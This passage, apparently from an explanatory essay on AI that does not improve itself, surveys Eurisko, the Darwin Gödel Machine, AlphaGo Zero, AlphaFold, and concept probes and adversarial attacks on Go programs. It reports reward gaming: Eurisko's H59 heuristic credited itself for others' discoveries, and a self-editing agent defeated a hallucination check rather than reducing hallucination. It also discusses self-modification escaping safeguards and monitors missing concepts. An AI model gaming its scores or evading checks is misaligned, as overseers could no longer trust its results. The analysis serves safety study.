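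Eurisko ran for about 1,300 hours of computer time on this task, and Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours, or roughly a hundred times in all. He removed heuristics that he thought were wrong and rewarded those that he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence of what Eurisko would have achieved unattended.

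### What Lenat had to correct

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a score of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not see at first what made it so valuable. After watching it carefully, he found that it got its score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, although it had contributed nothing.

This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually banned some self-modification by putting a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it.

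Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that Eurisko had created. That heuristic happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

Lenat had also stored the program's main control procedure as a set of units, so that Eurisko could improve it. He reported that its attempts always led to bugs, which he blamed on its inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Its edits elsewhere in the code were slightly more successful. Eurisko found that a fast test for whether two things are equal could often replace a slower one, and it began swapping them in its own code. Most of the swaps from slow to fast introduced bugs, though a few changes were real improvements. Once, it identified the basic building blocks of its programming language, began overwriting them and damaged the environment it was running in.

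### Why the improvement slowed

Lenat's paper does not measure Eurisko's overall ability over time, but several details suggest that gains became harder to find. As the program ran out of things to try in Traveller, its list of tasks for the game shrank until Eurisko merged it back into its general list for games. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to the mathematics it was studying. Lenat suspected that elementary mathematics had already been explored too thoroughly, or that he had organized the program's knowledge of the subject too rigidly.

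A more general obstacle was the size of the pieces Eurisko edited. AM had worked by altering short expressions in the programming language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small change to a two-line definition often produced another meaningful concept. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, most changes produced nonsense. Heuristics were even harder to edit, since many had conditions or actions longer than a page. Lenat spent years dividing them into small slots, each for a particular kind of test or action. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits started to produce useful heuristics again.

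Eurisko therefore depended on a good representation, and people had done much of the work of finding one. Lenat expected the program to stall unless it could keep adding new kinds of slot, and it did create an average of one for every seven heuristics. But a new kind of slot is harder to invent than a new rule about armor, so the improvements needed to keep the process going were among those the program was least able to make.

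Yampolskiy illustrates the general pattern with a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds it would gain nothing. It would run faster than the original but would not have learned any new way to optimize.

For decades, outsiders could not check Lenat's account. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that no one had seriously tried to confirm the results. A commenter on the post spent half an hour with Lenat's papers and still could not tell what the program's main loop looked like. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame found the code in November 2023 in a public archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected it until Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published a copy, *EURISKO*, that runs on a revived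 version of the Lisp system Lenat used. Running the program is not enough to repeat the tournament wins, because they depended partly on decisions Lenat made each morning.

One commenter in the 2009 discussion, probably Yudkowsky, was glad Eurisko's code was unavailable. He thought a safe AI would need precise self-modification, which requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying, whereas Eurisko threw together whatever worked. Lenat's experience mostly supports this description, since he learned which edits were harmful by running them.

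### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The later program takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead. "Darwin" refers to the growing population of variants that the system keeps.

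Each variant is a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one that ran commands and one that viewed, created and overwrote whole files. The agents could edit the scaffold, but the model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so any gains came from using the same model better.

Every agent that still works goes into an archive. At the start of a round, the program picks an agent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

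*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of test problems that the agent solved and *n* is the number of working descendants it has produced directly. The first factor favors agents with high scores, and the second favors those the system has not used much yet. An agent that solves half the problems and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only a fifth of them and has no offspring gets 0.047, so it has nearly the same chance of being picked. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it has a perfect score.

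A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads a log of the chosen agent failing at a problem. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The agent receives this request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is a copy of its own.

The system tries the new agent on ten problems to see whether it can still edit code, and moves on to larger sets if the agent does well. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than the agent it came from. Two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark had scored worse than the agents they came from.

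Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, using language models from late 2024 and early 2025. SWE-bench consists of real problems to fix in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the problems and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained tools for viewing a few lines of a file or replacing a single phrase. They also began attempting a problem several times and having a model choose the best answer.

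### How much the self-editing added

The researchers also ran versions of the system with a part removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 problems, so they differ a little from those on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
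| The best agent so far is always chosen | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, the later agents' improvements could not help with the editing. That version still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points compared with the full system's 30. The 11-point difference is the best available estimate of what self-editing added, but it is rough, partly because the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the fixed-editor version cost about $10,000. More money might not have closed the gap, though, because the fixed-editor version's gains tapered off early. The researchers repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, and the results varied by much less than the ten-point gap between it and the fixed-editor version.

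Without an archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress, because a single bad edit handicapped every later one. Bad edits were common, as they had been in Eurisko. Even in the full system, only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, and only 32.5% could in the versions without an archive or without self-editing. The full system discarded the failures and went back to earlier versions. A system that altered its only copy, or a copy already in use, would not have this protection.

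Some of the gains carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from Anthropic, solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems in the starting scaffold and 59.5% in the best scaffold the system had found. The scaffold the system had developed on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%, so that scaffold may have suited mainly the model it was developed with.

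The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best openly available, independently checked agent designed by people, though the researchers acknowledged that it fell short of the best private ones. A competent engineer would also have thought of editing files by line and trying a problem more than once. A KANSI project that banned this kind of self-modification in 2025 would have needed people to do some extra engineering, but they could have supplied every ability it gave up.

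That could change as language models improve. Zhang and colleagues thought the frozen model limited their system, and they suggested that later versions might rewrite their own training programs to produce a new model. Such a system could gain much more than better file editing, so the ban would mean giving up more.

### Where "itself" ends

It is not obvious that the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself, because each agent writes its changes into a copy and leaves the original unchanged in the archive. A rule that only stopped a program from editing its own running code would permit the whole experiment.

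Yampolskiy raised a similar puzzle. A few rounds of recursive self-improvement may leave little of a system's original source code, so "self" can hardly refer to the code. He suggested thinking of such a system as one that tries to create a different system better at achieving the same goals. This view supports a critic who commented on Arbital's KANSI entry and saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and one that designs AI.

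Yudkowsky's strictest wording of the ban presumably excludes both programs. His loosest wording, which allows weak changes if the representation stays mostly stable, applies differently to the two.

Eurisko kept changing its representation. When it was designing computer chips, for example, the slot that listed a device's parts became overcrowded, so Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. An alarm attached to the old slot would have stopped working, even though the chips had not changed. This is a small, real instance of the problem that Arbital's diamond example describes.

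The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only Python code, which engineers can read. Its language model's weights were frozen, so the model represented the world the same way after 80 rounds as before. The system might therefore satisfy the loosest version of the ban, at least if people reviewed the edits. But it would fail the other KANSI condition, because the model did most of the reasoning and nobody fully understands the algorithm it has learned.

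Other systems do change their weights. In SEAL, a method that researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, a language model writes some of its own training material. Given a new article, it might write out several conclusions that follow from it. An ordinary learning procedure then adjusts the model's weights to fit this text, and the model earns a reward if the adjusted version answers questions better. People can read the text, but they can't tell from it how the training changed the network. Training on new material can also damage what the model learned earlier. Researchers in continual learning are trying to solve this problem so that a network can keep learning for as long as it is used.

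Such a method would probably break even a loose version of the ban. Ordinary training, which the 2015 scenario relied on, also changes weights, but with SEAL the model influences what it will learn, and the learning might continue after people have finished studying the network. A project could pause to check the network again after each update, but it would then lose much of the benefit of continual learning.

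Memory files are at the other end of the range. Many agents keep notes in a text file and reread them before later tasks. This changes neither the code nor the weights. Some notes only record facts, such as where a user keeps certain documents, but others are instructions. If an agent writes that it should never replace AND with OR in a certain kind of test, and follows that note from then on, it has done roughly what Eurisko did with H12. Eurisko's heuristics were also stored text that the rest of the program read and followed. A ban that covers code but not notes would still let an agent change its own behavior in this way.

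Agents can also write their own tools. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, and especially its tools, while it works. Such tools are close to the calculator that Yudkowsky worried a KANSI system might build.

No definition of "itself" sorts all of these cases well. A more workable ban would cover any code, notes or training text a system writes that will affect how it handles later tasks, unless people have understood and approved it. Approval would have been easy for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced about six new agents a day. For an agent that writes new tools during every task, approval might require more reviewers than a project could afford. The ban would not cover an AI that improves somebody else's program, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does, unless the result was then used in the AI's own system.

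### Who judged the results, and who could read them

Eurisko used several standards of success. The rules of Traveller determined who won a simulated battle, and Lenat added his own judgment each morning. But between his visits, the program also scored its own heuristics, and those scores affected what it did next. The heuristic H59 could cheat because it had access to the records that determined its score.

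In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the whole standard for judging agents. They chose the benchmarks and wrote the code that picks agents and maintains the archive, and no agent could edit that code. The researchers assumed that an agent with a better score would also be better at editing agents, since both are coding tasks. This seems reasonable for small changes to a scaffold, but it is less clear that skill at fixing bugs would help an agent invent a better way to train a language model.

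An outside test can still be wrong, or an agent may find a way around it. In a side experiment on hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up, one agent raised its score by defeating the check instead of reducing hallucination. In the main experiments, the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could in principle have suggested writing the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the edits by hand and found no sign of this.

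Newer systems let the program change more of itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the same survey describes, rates an agent partly by how well all its descendants perform, but it keeps the basic idea of a growing family of agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Gödel Agent* and *Hyperagents* go further by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Lenat tried something similar with Eurisko's control code and got only bugs. Today's language models are much better programmers than Eurisko was, so that obstacle may be largely gone. But better programming doesn't solve his other problem, which was protecting the scores from the rules being scored, and a more capable programmer may find more ways around the protection.

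People could read the changes in both programs, but that was not always enough to understand them. H59 was a single rule in a language Lenat had helped design, yet he had to watch it run before he saw what it was doing. He noticed it because its score was extraordinary. A rule that received a little undeserved credit and settled at 600 might have stayed in the program for much longer. White_Flame found the recovered code dense and often without comments, so it may be hard today to find out why Eurisko contains a particular rule.

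The Darwin Gödel Machine has better records. Its archive keeps every working version and shows which agent it came from, so a reviewer can see exactly what changed between an agent and its parent. Zhang and colleagues still warned that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complicated for people to follow. A reviewer who approves each edit might still lose track of what the edits do together, just as Lenat could read every slot of a heuristic and misjudge how it worked as a whole.

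## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold: fixed learning procedures run at scale

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 are probably the closest real examples of the 2015 scenario. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the first to play the board game Go and the second to predict the shapes of proteins. It published the methods behind both, trained them on specialized hardware, and gave neither any way to rewrite its own code. Both are far too narrow to carry out a pivotal act, so they can't show whether a KANSI project would work. But they give some idea of how fast a fixed learning procedure can improve a system and how well the system's makers understand the result.

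### How AlphaGo Zero learned to play

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. They capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game has about 10^172 possible positions, so a strong program must choose well which moves to examine.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It uses a single neural network, *f_θ*(*s*) = (*p*, *v*), to evaluate moves and positions. Given a position *s*, the network outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v*, between −1 and 1, of whether the current player will win.

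The network could play by itself if it always chose the most probable move. AlphaGo Zero plays much better because it also looks ahead, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. During training it ran 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, at each step taking the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c*·*P*(*a*)·√*N*_total / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

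*P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have played it, and *N*_total is the number that have played any move from that position. *Q*(*a*) is the network's average estimate for the positions the move has led to, and *c* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average for every move that led there.

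Suppose *c* is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network's favorite move has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. A less obvious move has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average of 0.40, so it scores 0.40 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.60. The next simulation tries this move because its score is higher. If it keeps leading to good positions, its average will rise and it will get more of the remaining simulations.

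The program then favors the moves with the most visits. The search corrects many of the network's initial evaluations, because the network can often evaluate a move more accurately from the positions that follow it. In tests, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program had 5,185. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

Training closes part of this gap. As the program plays against itself, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves (*π*) and who eventually won (*z*). Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error

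*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*·log *p* + *λ*‖*θ*‖².

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The network gradually learns to guess immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. A search that uses the improved network is stronger, so it gives the network better moves to learn from.

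DeepMind started AlphaGo Zero's network with random weights and gave it no human games. In about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialized AI chips while the older version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online.

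The learning procedure did not change during a run. People had chosen the search formula, the error to reduce, the structure of the network and the rule for promoting a new network. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games. People also decided to retune the search settings for the 40-day run, and ran the tuning themselves using the network from the three-day run.

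Self-play is more recursive than training on a fixed set of examples, because the network helps produce the moves it learns from next. By the definition in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, gains in the content improve part of the improver, but they only make it better at Go. A stronger Go network is no better at designing search formulas, and it could not have replaced the existing one anyway. A KANSI project could presumably use such a loop without breaking its rules.

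### The 2017 dispute

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) counted the result as evidence for Yudkowsky's side of his 2008 argument with Robin Hanson. ("Foom" is their nickname for a sudden, very rapid rise in AI ability.) He understood Hanson to have argued that accumulated knowledge of each field and components from many specialized companies would keep any single project from pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result, and a single laboratory had built it from fairly simple parts.

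Yudkowsky also emphasized that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Most of his argument in 2008 had been about AI that improves itself, but people had achieved this progress by improving and simplifying an architecture. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", and admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

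DeepMind's own comparisons support him on architecture. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same games. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

Hanson replied that the debate had been about a broader question, whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the simple, general tools that computer science has long had for doing particular jobs better than people, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he thought managing that complexity was usually the main difficulty. In *How Different AGI Software*, a post about an exchange with Yudkowsky over Go, Hanson granted that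 a single innovation can sometimes matter a great deal but kept to his 2008 view that most gains come from many small ones.

Go suits this kind of learning unusually well because DeepMind could give the program the exact rules, which let it generate millions of realistic practice games, each with a clear winner. Chemists have no simulator as accurate. Yudkowsky replied that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn the game. Neither point shows how fast a broad system would improve.

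Hanson said the best evidence would be how complex broad systems turned out to be. Later large language models can write, program and do mathematics with one fairly simple architecture, which favors Yudkowsky's view. But companies also give these models specialized training data and tools, which supply some of the detail Hanson expected.

Even if Hanson was right about the economy, a ban on self-improvement does not guarantee that a KANSI project will progress slowly. Over its first three days, AlphaGo Zero's training program changed the weights 700,000 times, or nearly three times a second. Nobody could have checked after each change whether the network still represented a concept in the same place. A project could pause training and study a saved version for a month, which might be impossible with a system that controlled its own changes. But people would have to decide to pause, perhaps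 while a competitor kept going.

The speed also makes the design more competitive, because a project may not give up much by refusing self-improvement if a fixed procedure can produce such large gains. Yudkowsky later said that he could imagine a system reaching or passing human level through more computing power, without recursive self-improvement. He thought this made it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at an interesting level short of superintelligence, roughly where a KANSI system would have to operate.

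### AlphaFold and the protein-folding example

The example of a decisive system in Arbital's KANSI entry was an AI that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence.

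The program first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two places in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a matching change at the other. The network combines these clues with the known shapes of similar proteins, if there are any, and predicts a position for each atom. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

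DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, using 128 processor cores for a few weeks, which is much less computing power than the giant cluster in Yudkowsky's example. The team also had a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new one from scratch on both the measured structures and the confident predictions. The system learned partly from its own output, but people arranged this step and decided what to keep.

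The main test came in 2020 at CASP14, the fourteenth round of a competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The usual score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4,

where *P_d* is the percentage of amino acids within *d* ångströms of their measured position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the width of an atom.) AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Scientists informally consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

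AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. Many proteins also switch between several shapes or have parts with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 did not model drugs, DNA or other molecules attached to the protein. AlphaFold 3 added many of these in 2024, but predicting how proteins move remained much harder.

*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that AlphaFold did not solve the general protein folding problem. Natural proteins belong to a few thousand families and are a tiny, highly structured part of all possible sequences. AlphaFold could handle them because it had an enormous amount of data about them. This describes DeepMind's achievement fairly, but the general problem may matter less for engineering, because somebody designing a new protein can choose one whose shape is easy to predict.

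A narrow system therefore achieved much of the protein-folding half of Yudkowsky's example within five years, without needing or gaining general intelligence. Nobody has used it to build the nanotechnology he had in mind. Solving protein folding turned out to be a poor sign that an AI is close to a decisive level, unless the AI works out the science for itself.

AlphaFold is also better evidence for Hanson's view than AlphaGo Zero. It depended on decades of measurements by thousands of scientists, and its designers built a lot of knowledge about protein geometry into the network. But once those pieces were in place, one laboratory moved far ahead of everyone else.

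By 2026, structure prediction had become a routine step in designing new proteins, and general models could direct the work. Anthropic describes campaigns in which its language model Claude designed binders, proteins meant to attach to a chosen target. Claude ran each campaign autonomously from a single set of instructions about 16,000 words long. It ranked its designs mainly by the confidence scores from three structure predictors, and gave less weight to whether the predicted shapes matched the intended ones.

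In Yudkowsky's example, a general system solved protein folding on its own, whereas Claude used specialized programs that people had already built. This resembles the calculator problem, because some of the work happens in a separate program with its own representation. Here, though, people chose the tool and know when Claude uses it. Someone monitoring only Claude's reasoning would still not learn why a predictor ranked one protein above another.

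### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's engineers fully understood the learning procedures, but not necessarily what the networks had learned. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is a useful test case because it also learned chess by the same method. Players have spent centuries naming the ideas that matter in chess, so researchers can check whether the network represents them.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used simple programs called probes to test which layers of a network contain information about human chess concepts. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations *h*. A probe estimates the value of a concept, such as how freely a player's pieces can move, from a weighted sum of these numbers, *w*·*h* + *b*. If the estimates are accurate on new positions, the layer contains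 information about the concept. The researchers repeated this for many concepts, layers and stages of training.

The researchers found that the network represented a wide range of human concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Probes could often predict a concept better from the network's inner layers than from the board, so the network had apparently computed something useful about that concept. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important much later. A second training run developed in a very similar way.

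This is encouraging for the KANSI idea that people could recognize what a system is thinking about. But the probes show only a correlation, so a layer may contain information about the king's safety that the network never uses to choose a move. The reconstructions were also incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues described their results as far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero. An alarm built on such a probe could miss a concept that the network represented differently, or go off when the concept was present but had no effect.

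Searching for human concepts also can't reveal ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker ones it had considered. For each possible concept, they looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the preferred lines from the weaker ones using as few activations as possible. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI could learn it and use it to choose better moves.

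Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new ones. All four improved. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to prepare to regroup on the other side of the board.

The result suggests that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman system uses. But the study had only four players, and they may have learned to predict AlphaZero's moves without grasping the concepts the network used. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, and Schut and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss concepts stored in other ways. The concepts it misses matter at least as much for monitoring as those it finds.

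### A weakness that nobody had noticed

KataGo, a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, came out in 2019. Professionals used it to practice and to analyze their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that KataGo had a serious weakness that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before.

Researchers trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

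The next adversary exploited a deeper problem by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

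The adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. People also used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

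KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the new version searching 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses by training new adversaries against each.

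| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from more such positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses made attacks harder. An adversary not used in the nine rounds of training won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The adversary had needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Another adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 positions per move. It did so by getting the program to give away two stones for no reason, a mistake unrelated to rings.

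This is a serious problem for the claim that engineers understand an AI because they understand its learning procedure. KataGo's developers knew every step of that procedure, and after the first attack they also knew what kind of position to worry about. A novice can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation, but the programmers had no way to put that explanation into the network. They could only add examples and see whether the network generalized from them.

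The danger might be greater in Go than elsewhere, because an adversary can play huge numbers of practice games to find one bad habit. A KANSI project could limit access to its system, and a monitor may not need to understand every decision to notice a forbidden subject. Still, years of expert use had not exposed KataGo's weakness, and a powerful AI doing new science would meet situations that nobody had tested, even without an opponent looking for them.

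Finding the weakness also did not explain it. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighboring areas of the board, had learned a local test for whether a group was safe, and that this test failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues built the vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, partly to check this. It had the same weakness, so they suspected self-play instead, because a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent who exploits its mistakes. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed only by the stone that completed a ring, and found that a few channels in layer 26 produced very different values. This suggested where the error arose, but the researchers had still not worked out the calculation behind it.

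## Reading the algorithm that a neural network has learned

KataGo's developers understood its learning procedure but could not explain its mistake. A KANSI project that used a trained network would also understand only the learning procedure at first, and would have to work out what the network had learned after training it.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a dangerous form of this gap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They argued that gradient descent might produce a network that itself searches for plans and ranks them by its own standard. That standard could differ from the error the programmers had chosen to reduce, and reading the training program would not reveal the difference. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued more broadly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that modern AIs are grown rather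 than crafted. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), noting that someone can plant a tomato seed, water it and pull the weeds without learning how the plant works.

The comparison to tomatoes leaves open whether people can learn the algorithm later, since botanists know a lot about them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and activations.

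Researchers can understand a network's algorithm to different degrees. Those who found ideas like king safety inside AlphaZero could say what some of its activations represented, but not how the network combined them to choose a move. With a complete account, someone could write the algorithm down, run it in place of the network and get the same answers, including the same mistakes.

### Addition on a circle

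The best-known network that comes close to this standard is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that only adds numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 is one more than 7. The network had a single layer and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

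Nanda and colleagues found that the network had arranged the numbers around a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and a full turn brings the total back to zero, as modular addition requires. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the network can get the combined angle from products of values it already has:

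cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

Its last step gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly

*S*(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

summed over a few frequencies *k*. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, where *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of *p*. For *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the scores are:

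| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. Every frequency gives the right answer its highest score, but the scores for wrong answers vary between frequencies, so adding the frequencies together widens the gap. This matters more with a larger modulus. With *p* = 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

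A pattern like this could be a coincidence or a side effect of some other calculation, so the researchers tested it with ablation, which means removing a part and measuring the damage. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%, so the rest had apparently been adding to the error. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with simple formulas in sines and cosines. This raised the error by only 3%, and the network still got the same share of sums right. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, so this account isn't quite complete.

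During training, the network soon got every practice sum right, but it did badly on new sums until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network. They found that it had started to form after about 1,400 passes and had gradually replaced memorized answers while the scores on both practice and new sums stayed flat.

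A network can change its method almost entirely without any visible change in what it does, so a KANSI team that watched only its behavior would notice late. Tracking the five frequencies would have shown the change coming thousands of passes earlier, but the researchers learned which frequencies to track by taking apart the finished network. They acknowledged that they still had no general way to predict when the jump would happen. The work also took a lot of manual effort, even though the network performs only one task with one mechanism.

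### Similar networks, different algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that networks trained on modular addition do not always learn the algorithm above, which it calls the Clock. Networks with a similar structure often learned another, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The average lies in a useful direction, halfway between the two points, but it is closer to the center when the points are farther apart, so the signal is weaker for some pairs of numbers than for others.

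The researchers varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer's input. At certain settings, the learned algorithm switched sharply between the Clock and the Pizza. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and some learned more complicated methods.

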